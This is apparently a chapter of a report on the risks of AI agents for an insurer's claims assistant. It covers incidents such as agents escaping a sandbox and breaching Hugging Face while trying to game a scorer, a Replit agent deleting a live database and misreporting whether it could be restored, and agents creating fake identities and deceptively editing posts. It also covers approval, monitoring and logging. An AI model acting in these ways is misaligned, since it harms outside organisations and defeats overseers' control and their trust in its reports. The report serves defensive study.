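| Factual mistake | It wrongly concludes that another program installs them | It takes the only copy for a duplicate |
| Misread instruction | The operator wanted no restarts this week, and it assumes he meant ever | The handler meant temporary files, and it includes anything old |
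| Shortcut | Restarts count against uptime | The target was 30% free space, and this was the largest folder |
| Crossing a known limit | Its instructions require updates within a week | Its instructions forbid deleting claim records |

An agent can take a shortcut and cross a known limit at the same time. Crossing a known limit should still have its own row, because it shows that telling the agent about the limit wasn't enough. If nobody had mentioned claim records to the agent, a clearer instruction might have saved the photographs.

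A log that records only the deletion can't show what caused it. An investigator could rerun the task on a copy of the disk and change one thing at a time. If the agent deletes the photographs in 8 of 20 reruns with the original instruction, but in none of 20 when the instruction is "delete temporary files only", the original wording was probably at fault. Asking the agent for its reasons is less reliable, because a model can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it produced the action.

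### Leaked passwords and a deleted database

A quality-assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a configuration file for an access token it needed, but the file also held passwords for the company's live systems and a token for its personnel system. According to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, the assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks and sent the contents to an outside AI service each time. When it later encountered a copy of the project without the file, it collected every environment variable on the computer, which exposed more passwords.

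The assistant had permission to fetch one token, but it took a shortcut and read the entire file, which also contained live passwords. Everything it read went to the provider, so the passwords leaked without the assistant deciding to send them. Whoever stored them beside the token made the leak very likely. The assistant eventually recognised the problem and advised replacing the passwords, but agents often start each session with no record of earlier warnings.

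The story comes from NordLayer, a security company that saw the sessions through its own monitoring product. The article doesn't name the affected company, so outsiders can't check the details.

A deletion in July 2025 is much better documented. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a network for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without his approval, but it ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and about as many companies. The agent also reported that the data couldn't be restored, but the restore worked when Lemkin tried it. Lemkin published screenshots, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and apologised.

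Lemkin's instruction was clear, so the agent crossed a known limit. It may also have made a factual mistake, because it wrote afterwards that the database had looked empty. Its false statement about the restore was a separate error, and Lemkin could have lost the data if he had believed it.

Unauthorised actions that no attacker caused are hard to count. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, published by Cyera, which sells data-security software, advertises 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker. Calculating a rate would also require the number of agents that ran without trouble, and each case counts as evidence only once it has been traced to a witness or a record.

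### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best evidence about agents crossing limits comes from tests at AI developers. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to exploit it to retrieve a hidden string. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are closed environments with no direct route to the internet. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop customers from using its models for hacking, to measure what the models could do.

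METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered one another through a shared store of software packages and used it as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

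OpenAI reports in its technical account that agents had reached the internet by 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process its datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

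Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board.

OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, since many had already judged their tasks impossible. The agents had worked out the hidden strings within hours, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI hadn't implemented that check, so the agents could have submitted the strings and passed.

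The agents therefore took an elaborate shortcut partly because of a factual mistake. They also broke their instructions, which told them to use only the specified flaw. METR found that the agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope, but joined anyway to help the group look for a way to cheat.

METR's investigation had limits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI could redact the report. The transcripts were so long that the team relied on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that their account of the transcripts was misleading.

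OpenAI had warnings before the break-in. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of the package store. It replaced the store and resumed the tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs the company missed or didn't act on.

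### Three breaches in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own hacking tests. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, reports that Anthropic examined 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six that had led to unauthorised access at three organisations. The models were meant to attack fictional targets in an isolated environment, but a misconfiguration had given them internet access.

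Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, points out that the three models involved behaved differently once they had evidence that a target was real. IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* describes what each model did. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real but carried on, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded in the hour it was available. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

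The earliest of these runs was in April, and Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July. Two of them hadn't noticed anything. An organisation that waits for the victim to complain may therefore never learn what its agent did.

### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. The agents had to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks, with the developers' filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 19 unsanctioned actions between 25 and 28 July, in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%).

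| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but he refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. AISI found no resulting harm. However, Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute considered this its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person by an agent that had not been specifically told to deceive.

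Unlike OpenAI's agents, these agents didn't break out of their sandbox. Nobody had told them not to deceive people or misuse the internet, so for the most part they were taking shortcuts rather than crossing a stated limit. Their behaviour was still unauthorised, because GitHub, which hosts the project, confirmed that some of the actions violated its terms.

The rate for Mythos 5 was about 21%, against 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That gap would be unlikely to arise by chance if the runs were independent, but they weren't, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions were also part of one agent's sustained effort, so 8% is a poor estimate of how often agents in general would take such actions. The five other models had only 44 runs between them, too few to conclude that any of them wouldn't do so.

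### What tests without safeguards show about customers' agents

Developers switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do, because a model with its filters on may refuse the test. The results therefore matter to anyone who uses models without those filters, including the developers. They also show that a model can carry out a long series of unauthorised actions without a person directing each step.

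They can't show how often a customer's agent will do so. OpenAI later measured how often agents in ExploitGym compromised systems outside the test. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell more than 100-fold when OpenAI used the instructions and surrounding software from its products. The company also found that its reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. Anthropic likewise said the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. Both companies were assessing their own products, so independent tests would carry more weight.

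A hundredfold reduction may still leave many incidents. If 10% of unprotected runs ended in a break-in, the protected rate would be 0.1%, or one in every 1,000 runs. The reduction also applies only to hacking. A filter that recognises an attack on a server might not stop an agent from deleting a database, since programmers often have good reasons to delete databases.

The tests also differ from office work because the agents were supposed to be attacking something. Breaking into a second computer is a smaller step for an agent that has to break into one than for an agent that drafts letters. But OpenAI also found the behaviour when training agents on ordinary tasks. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files it couldn't reach. It tried to compromise the package store to get internet access, and failed. Another agent had to publish a post with a specific time on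 a site that had no way to set one. It gave itself administrator rights on the machine and used them to change the time.

These agents also worked without product safeguards. But NordLayer's coding assistant did something similar, though milder, in ordinary use. When it couldn't find its configuration file, it collected all the computer's environment variables. Customers can expect trouble mostly when a task is blocked and the agent has more access than the task needs.

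### Faulty configuration or a disposition in the models

One reading of the 2026 incidents is that the people who set up the tests were to blame. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in an international register of AI incidents, attributes the Anthropic cases to misconfigured environments. AISI found that some of its prompts wrongly led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. OpenAI gave many agents the same credentials for the package store and let tests continue after warnings. If the organisations had fixed these problems, most of the harm wouldn't have happened.

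The other explanation is that the models are disposed to get around obstacles. AISI saw unsanctioned actions even in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly. Anthropic's research model stopped when its target looked real, while Opus 4.7 continued. OpenAI reviewed a training run behind its research model and found that the agents probed forbidden infrastructure more often as training went on. Some of that probing had earned rewards, which makes a model more likely to repeat it.

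The two readings fit together if an incident requires both an opening and an agent that uses it:

*P*(incident) = *P*(opening) × *P*(agent uses it | opening)

Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 are about one in 23,500. The rate could be this low because models rarely exploit an opening, or because few runs offered a real organisation to attack. The Hugging Face case provides more evidence about how often models exploit an opening. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them joined it. These agents were a selected group, since OpenAI had launched tens of thousands and most never took part in the board.

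The evidence suggests that models have a disposition to take unauthorised actions, but that it depends heavily on circumstances. Configuration alone can't explain why one model stopped and another carried on, although the tasks differed and the cases are few. But if the disposition were fixed, it would be hard to explain why new instructions and software would reduce break-ins a hundredfold. An impossible task, a large budget and encouragement from other agents all seem to make the behaviour more likely.

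After the first two disclosures, Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that they didn't establish an industry pattern. More disclosures followed within two weeks. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists a case in which Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 breached an outside company during a hacking test, and another in which Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, left its sandbox to look up answers. A peculiarity of one company's training is therefore unlikely to explain these incidents.

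It is still unclear how training produces the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants developers to log such incidents and investigate what caused them, ideally with independent researchers. METR's work at OpenAI did not cover training, so the main evidence on training's role comes from OpenAI itself.

### Limiting the damage

An insurer has to act before researchers settle this question. It can do so because some precautions reduce the loss whether the assistant made a mistake, misread a request or ignored a rule.

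A test copy of the database lets the assistant work with invented customers until staff have seen how it behaves. The copy needs its own credentials, because an assistant that also has the password to the live database can still damage the live data. After Lemkin's data was deleted, Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones.

The insurer can also make changes in stages. Suppose the assistant has to correct the addresses on 50,000 policies and gets 2% of them wrong. If staff check the first 100, they have about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of seeing at least one error, and can then stop before the remaining 49,900. But if the fault affects only one policy in 10,000, they will see it in a batch of 100 just 1% of the time, so staging works best against common errors. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly recommend increasing an agent's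 access and autonomy gradually, and reducing them after failures.

Backups help only if the assistant can't change them. The insurer should keep them under a separate account and practise restoring from them, partly so that it doesn't have to rely on an agent's claim about whether a restore will work. It should also keep old versions. The password leak lasted three weeks. If an assistant corrupted claim records for that long, a system that kept only the last seven nightly backups would have only damaged copies.

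Some actions can be made reversible by delaying them. The assistant can move a file to a bin that empties after 30 days, or put payments in a queue that runs at the end of the afternoon. A disclosure can't be undone, and although the insurer can limit the harm from a leaked password by replacing it, it can't do the same for Helen Marsh's medical history.

Spending limits should cover totals as well as single payments. A payment system that blocks anything above £500 would still allow 200 payments of £499, a total of £99,800. A daily limit of £5,000 would stop the assistant after ten of those payments. Limits on computing time are also useful, since OpenAI's agents were more likely to join the message board when they could do more reasoning. An assistant that has failed at a task for an hour should hand it to a person, and the agencies recommend that agents stop and escalate when they are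 uncertain.

Finally, someone must have the authority to stop the assistant and know when to use it. AISI ended all its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of its alert. At OpenAI, the June run continued after an alert, and the agents' activity brought down the package store a week later. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer quoted by TechTarget, warns that an agent can follow one wrong decision with further actions that make things worse, so each hour of delay may add to the repair work.

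Stopping the program isn't enough if its credentials still work. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found signing keys that earlier agents had left in the package store and used them to regain administrator access. The insurer's stop procedure should therefore cancel every token and key the assistant could have used or copied, halt its queued payments, and check for accounts it may have created.

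## Human approval, records and responsibility

A stop procedure is useful only if somebody notices that the assistant has gone wrong. A person can approve an action before the agent takes it, watch it work, or review the results afterwards. Suppose the claims assistant is about to pay the plumber's £640 invoice a second time. If a handler has to approve the payment, she can prevent it. If she is only watching, she has to react before the money leaves. If she reviews the day's payments that evening, she can only ask for the money back, but the mistake is much easier to see because she has both payments in front of her.

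For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115 more. Of those who answered, 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect an agent while it works, and 52.3% said they check the result after it finishes.

### What approval assumes

Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the industry group, calls human oversight a core safeguard for agents. But it also asks whether approvals that users passively click through create only the "illusion of oversight". Approval makes an agent safe if four things are true:

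1. The agent's harmful actions reach a person before they run.
2. The person understands what each action would do.
3. She has the time and attention to judge it.
4. She is free to refuse, and refusing prevents the harm.

### Whether people see and understand the requests

Agents take many actions without human approval because users have switched off the approval requests. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who were new to Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users had at some point turned off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. Some of these exceptions are broader than they look. For example, a rule that lets an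 agent run any Python program also lets it run one that deletes files.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had turned on automatic approval. The paper counts only cases that went wrong, so it can't show how often automatic approval leads to damage.

Requests that do reach a person are often hard to understand. Most products show only the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but a user who approves it allows whatever that script contains. When Salerno and colleagues asked practitioners about permissions, only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and people tend to overstate how careful they are in such surveys.

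Clearer wording does not ensure that people block actions that go too far. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the task. The software described every action in plain language, but participants who had to approve each action blocked only 59.6% of those that went too far.

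Some of those approvals may have been sensible. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. The money and messages were also imaginary. But about a third of the same group let the assistant read private messages, so people who understand a request don't necessarily compare it with the task they set.

### Fifty harmful requests a year

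Suppose the claims assistant sends a handler 200 requests a day for 250 working days, and one request in 1,000 is harmful. She sees 50,000 requests in a year, and 50 of them are harmful. Five harmful requests get through if she catches 90% of them, and 25 get through if she catches half.

The only large measurement of this catch rate comes from Anthropic. The company paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to do coding work with an agent. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. A handler who caught 13.6% would let about 43 of the 50 harmful requests through.

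Anthropic sells the automatic reviewer that it compared with these testers. The testers also had little to lose, because they weren't working on their own projects. But even if handlers were four times as attentive, they would still miss nearly half of the harmful requests.

Anthropic also cites Claude Code users' 97% approval rate for permission requests. That figure is weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests are harmless. If one in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Only the share of harmful requests that reviewers refuse shows whether approval works. The insurer could measure this share among its own handlers by occasionally inserting a test request that they ought to refuse.

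Part of the problem is time. The people in Yan's study who approved every action spent about 8 seconds on each. At that speed, a reviewer can get through 200 requests a day in about 27 minutes, but can't look up whether the insurer has already paid an invoice. A third of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues admitted they had become less careful over time.

### When the answer is no

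A claims handler may be formally free to refuse but have good reasons not to. If her manager counts the claims she closes each day, every refusal lowers her count, while a harmful approval may never be discovered.

Refusing one action may also fail to prevent the harm, because an agent that can't do something one way often tries another. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. If the handler refuses to let the assistant email a claim file to an outside address, the assistant might try to upload the file instead. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users reject a whole approach as well as a single action.

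### Approval by risk and reversibility

A person who sees fewer requests can spend longer on each. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way to choose which requests a person sees. The software first blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, then allows anything on a list of safe ones, and sends the rest to a person. The designer sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. The insurer's version might look like this:

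| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Little damage** | Drafting a letter: no approval | Acknowledging a claim by email: no approval, but staff check a sample |
| **Serious damage** | Correcting thousands of addresses, with a backup: approval after a trial batch | Paying a new account or sending out a medical file: approval every time |

Anthropic used a language model to classify a sample of almost a million tool calls by customers' agents, and estimated that only 0.8% of the actions were irreversible. If that share held for the claims assistant, a handler would review one or two of its 200 daily requests and could spend several minutes on each. The insurer's share would probably be higher, because a claims assistant sends letters and money. Nearly half of Anthropic's sample was software engineering, where people can undo most changes.

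Opening a file of passwords or a restricted medical report belongs among the actions that are hard to undo. Reading changes nothing on the insurer's computers, but the provider receives everything the assistant reads. Reading is easy to misclassify because people tend to be more comfortable allowing it. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% of respondents said they were more willing to grant read-only access.

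The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies say that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. An agent that wrongly classifies a payment as routine would also classify it as not needing approval. It can still be useful for an agent to stop and ask when it is unsure, as long as the fixed rules apply whether or not it asks.

Leaving the rules to each user doesn't work well either. Some of Yan's participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later, and they then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. The share of excessive actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among participants who reviewed every action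 individually.

The reason isn't clear, but having written the rules may have made people feel that the assistant was under control. Yan assigned some of the participants to this group after the random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison less reliable. Still, the study suggests that the insurer's managers should decide which actions the assistant may never take, instead of giving every handler a settings page.

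### A second model as the reviewer

Developers have begun to replace human approval with a second model. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced a separate agent that reviews any action that would take Codex outside its sandbox (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, 2026). Anthropic made a similar system, auto mode, the default on several Claude Code plans in August. By 12 November it was the usual starting mode on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

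In auto mode, a classifier checks each tool call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking for approval.

Anthropic ran the same 1,053 dangerous commands through auto mode, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. At that rate, a reviewer would let through 5 or 6 of the 50 harmful requests in the example, compared with 43 for the human testers. Unlike the testers, auto mode was no worse at the end of a long session. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same test, so the comparison covers only missed dangerous commands.

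The company also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

Adding a human reviewer to auto mode would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. People refused 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, compared with the roughly 16 expected if the two reviewers' errors were unrelated. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that approval by several reviewers works only if they have different information and make fairly unrelated mistakes. Two copies of the same model are especially likely to share mistakes.

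A second model can also be deceived by an attacker, and it has only the information the software gives it. For example, sending code to a shared store is a leak only if the store is public, so Anthropic had to give the classifier that information separately. Apollo Research, a safety company that attacked auto mode for Anthropic, helped reduce the share of its synthetic attacks that succeeded from 12% to 7%, partly by having the developers supply more context of this kind.

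The second model's effect also depends on whether it blocks an action or only reports it. In Yan's study, a third group had a model that picked out all seven excessive actions and asked the participant about each. The participants still approved 46% of them.

The insurer could sensibly let the second model block actions by itself and reserve human approval for a short list of payments and disclosures that its managers have chosen. Anthropic likewise recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, even in auto mode.

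### Watching an agent work

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions individually than new users but interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they are actively monitoring the agent. That may be partly true, but users most often interrupted to supply technical information or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%), and few of those interruptions can have prevented a disaster.

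Watching agents also becomes impractical as their number grows. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed said it was impossible to tell what his agent's helpers were doing. Nobody could have followed the 1,200 agents in OpenAI's July test by reading along. The Frontier Model Forum expects oversight to move towards software that monitors routine steps and calls in a person only for consequential or uncertain ones.

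### What a log should contain

To review the agent's actions afterwards, the insurer needs a record, for every action, of who delegated the task, what the agent had read, which tool it called and with which arguments. The record for the second payment to the plumber might contain the following.

| What to record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who delegated the task | The handler, at 14:02 |
| Which agent acted | The claims assistant, with the versions of its model and instructions |
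| What it read | The customer's reminder and the attached invoice |
| Tool and arguments | Payment tool: £640, the plumber's account, the invoice number |
| Who or what allowed it | The handler, four seconds after the request appeared |
| Result | Payment accepted, with the bank's reference |

An investigator can see from this that the assistant never opened the list of earlier payments, and that the handler almost certainly didn't either. The insurer could then change the payment system to reject an invoice number it has already paid. If the log contained only "£640 paid", the investigator might blame the customer for sending the invoice twice.

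The agent's own account can't replace such a record, because it may be false. The Replit agent, for example, falsely claimed that the deleted data couldn't be restored. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62.6% of practitioners sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. An agent's written reasoning is still worth keeping because it can give investigators clues, as it did for METR's.

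The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend running agents where they can't write to the logs, comparing what agents report with what other systems recorded, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete a log before it goes ahead. They also warn that agents' logs can become enormous and repetitive.

Logs also create a privacy problem. If the log copies everything the assistant reads, it will soon hold thousands of medical reports, and an intruder could take them all by stealing one file. The insurer can instead record each document's name and hash, which is enough to prove later which version the assistant read.

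### The agencies' advice and actual use

The advice on approval and logging comes from joint guidance by six cyber security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance sorts the risks of agents into five classes. The examples here apply these classes to the insurer.

| Class of risk | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has too much access, or an attacker takes over its identity | The assistant can open personnel files |
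| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure from the start | The assistant checks a handler's permissions only when it starts up |
| Behaviour | The agent acts in a way nobody intended, with or without an attacker | It pays an invoice twice |
| Structural | A fault spreads between connected agents and tools | A fraud-checking agent invents a result, and the claims assistant relies on it |
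| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an action or who must answer for it | Four agents handle a payment and keep separate logs |

The agencies' broadest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency.

Many organisations already use agents much more widely than that. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that among people using OpenAI's products at other organisations, the share using Codex rose from almost zero in August 2025 to about 17% in June 2026. OpenAI says the number of non-developers using Codex at organisations grew 189-fold over a similar period, though from a tiny base. The Next Web points out that OpenAI supplied all these statistics about its own product.

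The number of users doesn't show how risky their tasks are. Anthropic found that the vast majority of agents' actions on its platform were low-risk. But its sample included agents that retrieved patients' medical records, made changes to live websites and traded cryptocurrency, though some of these may have been simulations.

The insurer's use of the claims assistant plainly doesn't follow the advice. The insurer could come closer by limiting the assistant to acknowledging claims and answering questions about cover. The agencies evidently don't expect everyone to comply, because the same guidance explains how to control high-stakes actions, with approval from several agents and a person. The advice is best read as a starting point from which organisations gradually increase an agent's access and autonomy, as the agencies also recommend.

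### Who is responsible for what

The Frontier Model Forum argues that responsibility should follow control. Each party should secure the parts of the system that it can change.

| Party | Main duties | In the insurer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Assess the model's general risks and make it resist prompt injection and misuse of tools | The provider trains the model to ignore orders in invoices |
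| Deployer | Isolate the agent, limit its access, monitor it and keep logs | The insurer decides which files and payments the assistant can reach |
| Tool supplier | Provide tools that developers and deployers can safely build in | The maker of the email connector keeps its code free of hidden functions |
| User | Choose suitable tasks, and grant and withdraw permissions | The handler doesn't ask the assistant to do what she couldn't do herself |

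The forum's brief also mentions outside businesses, such as shops and websites, which may be able to detect what an agent is authorised to do. It defines tool suppliers but adds little else about them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners place more of the responsibility for tools on whoever builds or runs the agent, who should verify outside components and keep a list of approved ones.

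The division is reasonable, but it can push too much responsibility towards the user. The forum observes that the damage an agent can do grows with the permissions its user has granted, but at work the employer usually grants them. Suppose a hidden instruction in an invoice leads the assistant to email a claim file to a stranger, and the handler approved the email as her 180th request that day. Her name in the log makes her easy to blame, but she couldn't choose the model, remove the email tool or reduce the number of requests. The insurer could have done at least two of those things. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position, who take the blame for a system they barely controlled.

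### What the law requires now

Most of the insurer's legal duties come from laws that are older than AI agents. The GDPR has applied since 25 May 2018, and the United Kingdom kept a very similar law when it left the EU. Both require organisations to protect personal data with security that suits the risk, to have a contract with any company that processes the data for them, and to report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. These duties are the same whether a clerk or an agent emailed the medical report to the wrong person. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since 17 January 2025, also requires EU insurers to manage the risks of their technology suppliers and report major incidents.

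Weak approval can be a legal problem too. The GDPR restricts decisions made by software alone when they have legal or similarly serious effects. European regulators said in 2018 guidance that a company can't avoid this restriction by adding a person whose approval is only a formality. If the assistant recommends rejecting a large claim and a handler agrees four seconds later, the insurer may have trouble showing that a human made the decision.

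The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties for deployers of high-risk systems don't apply yet. Those duties include assigning oversight to competent people and keeping logs for at least six months. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers pricing for life and health insurance but not household insurance claims.

Companies have had little success blaming their software. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable for wrong advice from its website's chatbot, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling was on a small claim and does not bind other courts, but an insurer would probably also be held liable if its AI assistant's answers overstated what a customer was entitled to.

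### Whether AI security needs its own discipline

The agencies want organisations to handle AI within their existing cyber security practice, not as a separate discipline. They argue that AI systems face many of the same threats as other IT systems, and that organisations already know how to use access control, monitoring and incident response against them.

The Frontier Model Forum says agents bring a new class of problems that existing frameworks, such as the NIST Cybersecurity Framework (first released in 2014), were not designed for. *AI Security Priorities* adds that systems for managing access are designed for people with stable roles and fairly predictable habits, whereas agents work faster and less predictably. If staff have to approve everything agents do, they will tire and stop reading the requests.

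The forum and the agencies disagree less than they seem to. The forum accepts that existing frameworks still apply to infrastructure, and the agencies concede that rules made for people don't always suit AI agents. NIST's draft profile adds AI to its existing framework rather than replacing that framework.

Many of the failures were also ordinary IT faults. The thieves in the Drift case used stolen credentials, and the salary spreadsheet was in an open folder. If a company set up a separate AI security team, such faults might go unfixed, because the AI team would see them as IT problems and the IT team would see the assistant as the AI team's responsibility. That is a good reason to put one department in charge.

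Still, that department may not have all the skills it needs. An engineer may expect to fix prompt injection the way they would fix SQL injection, trust a filter's published score, or assume that deleting a customer's file removes it from a trained model. The insurer could hire or train a few specialists and have them report to the security manager who decides what the claims assistant may open and what it may pay.
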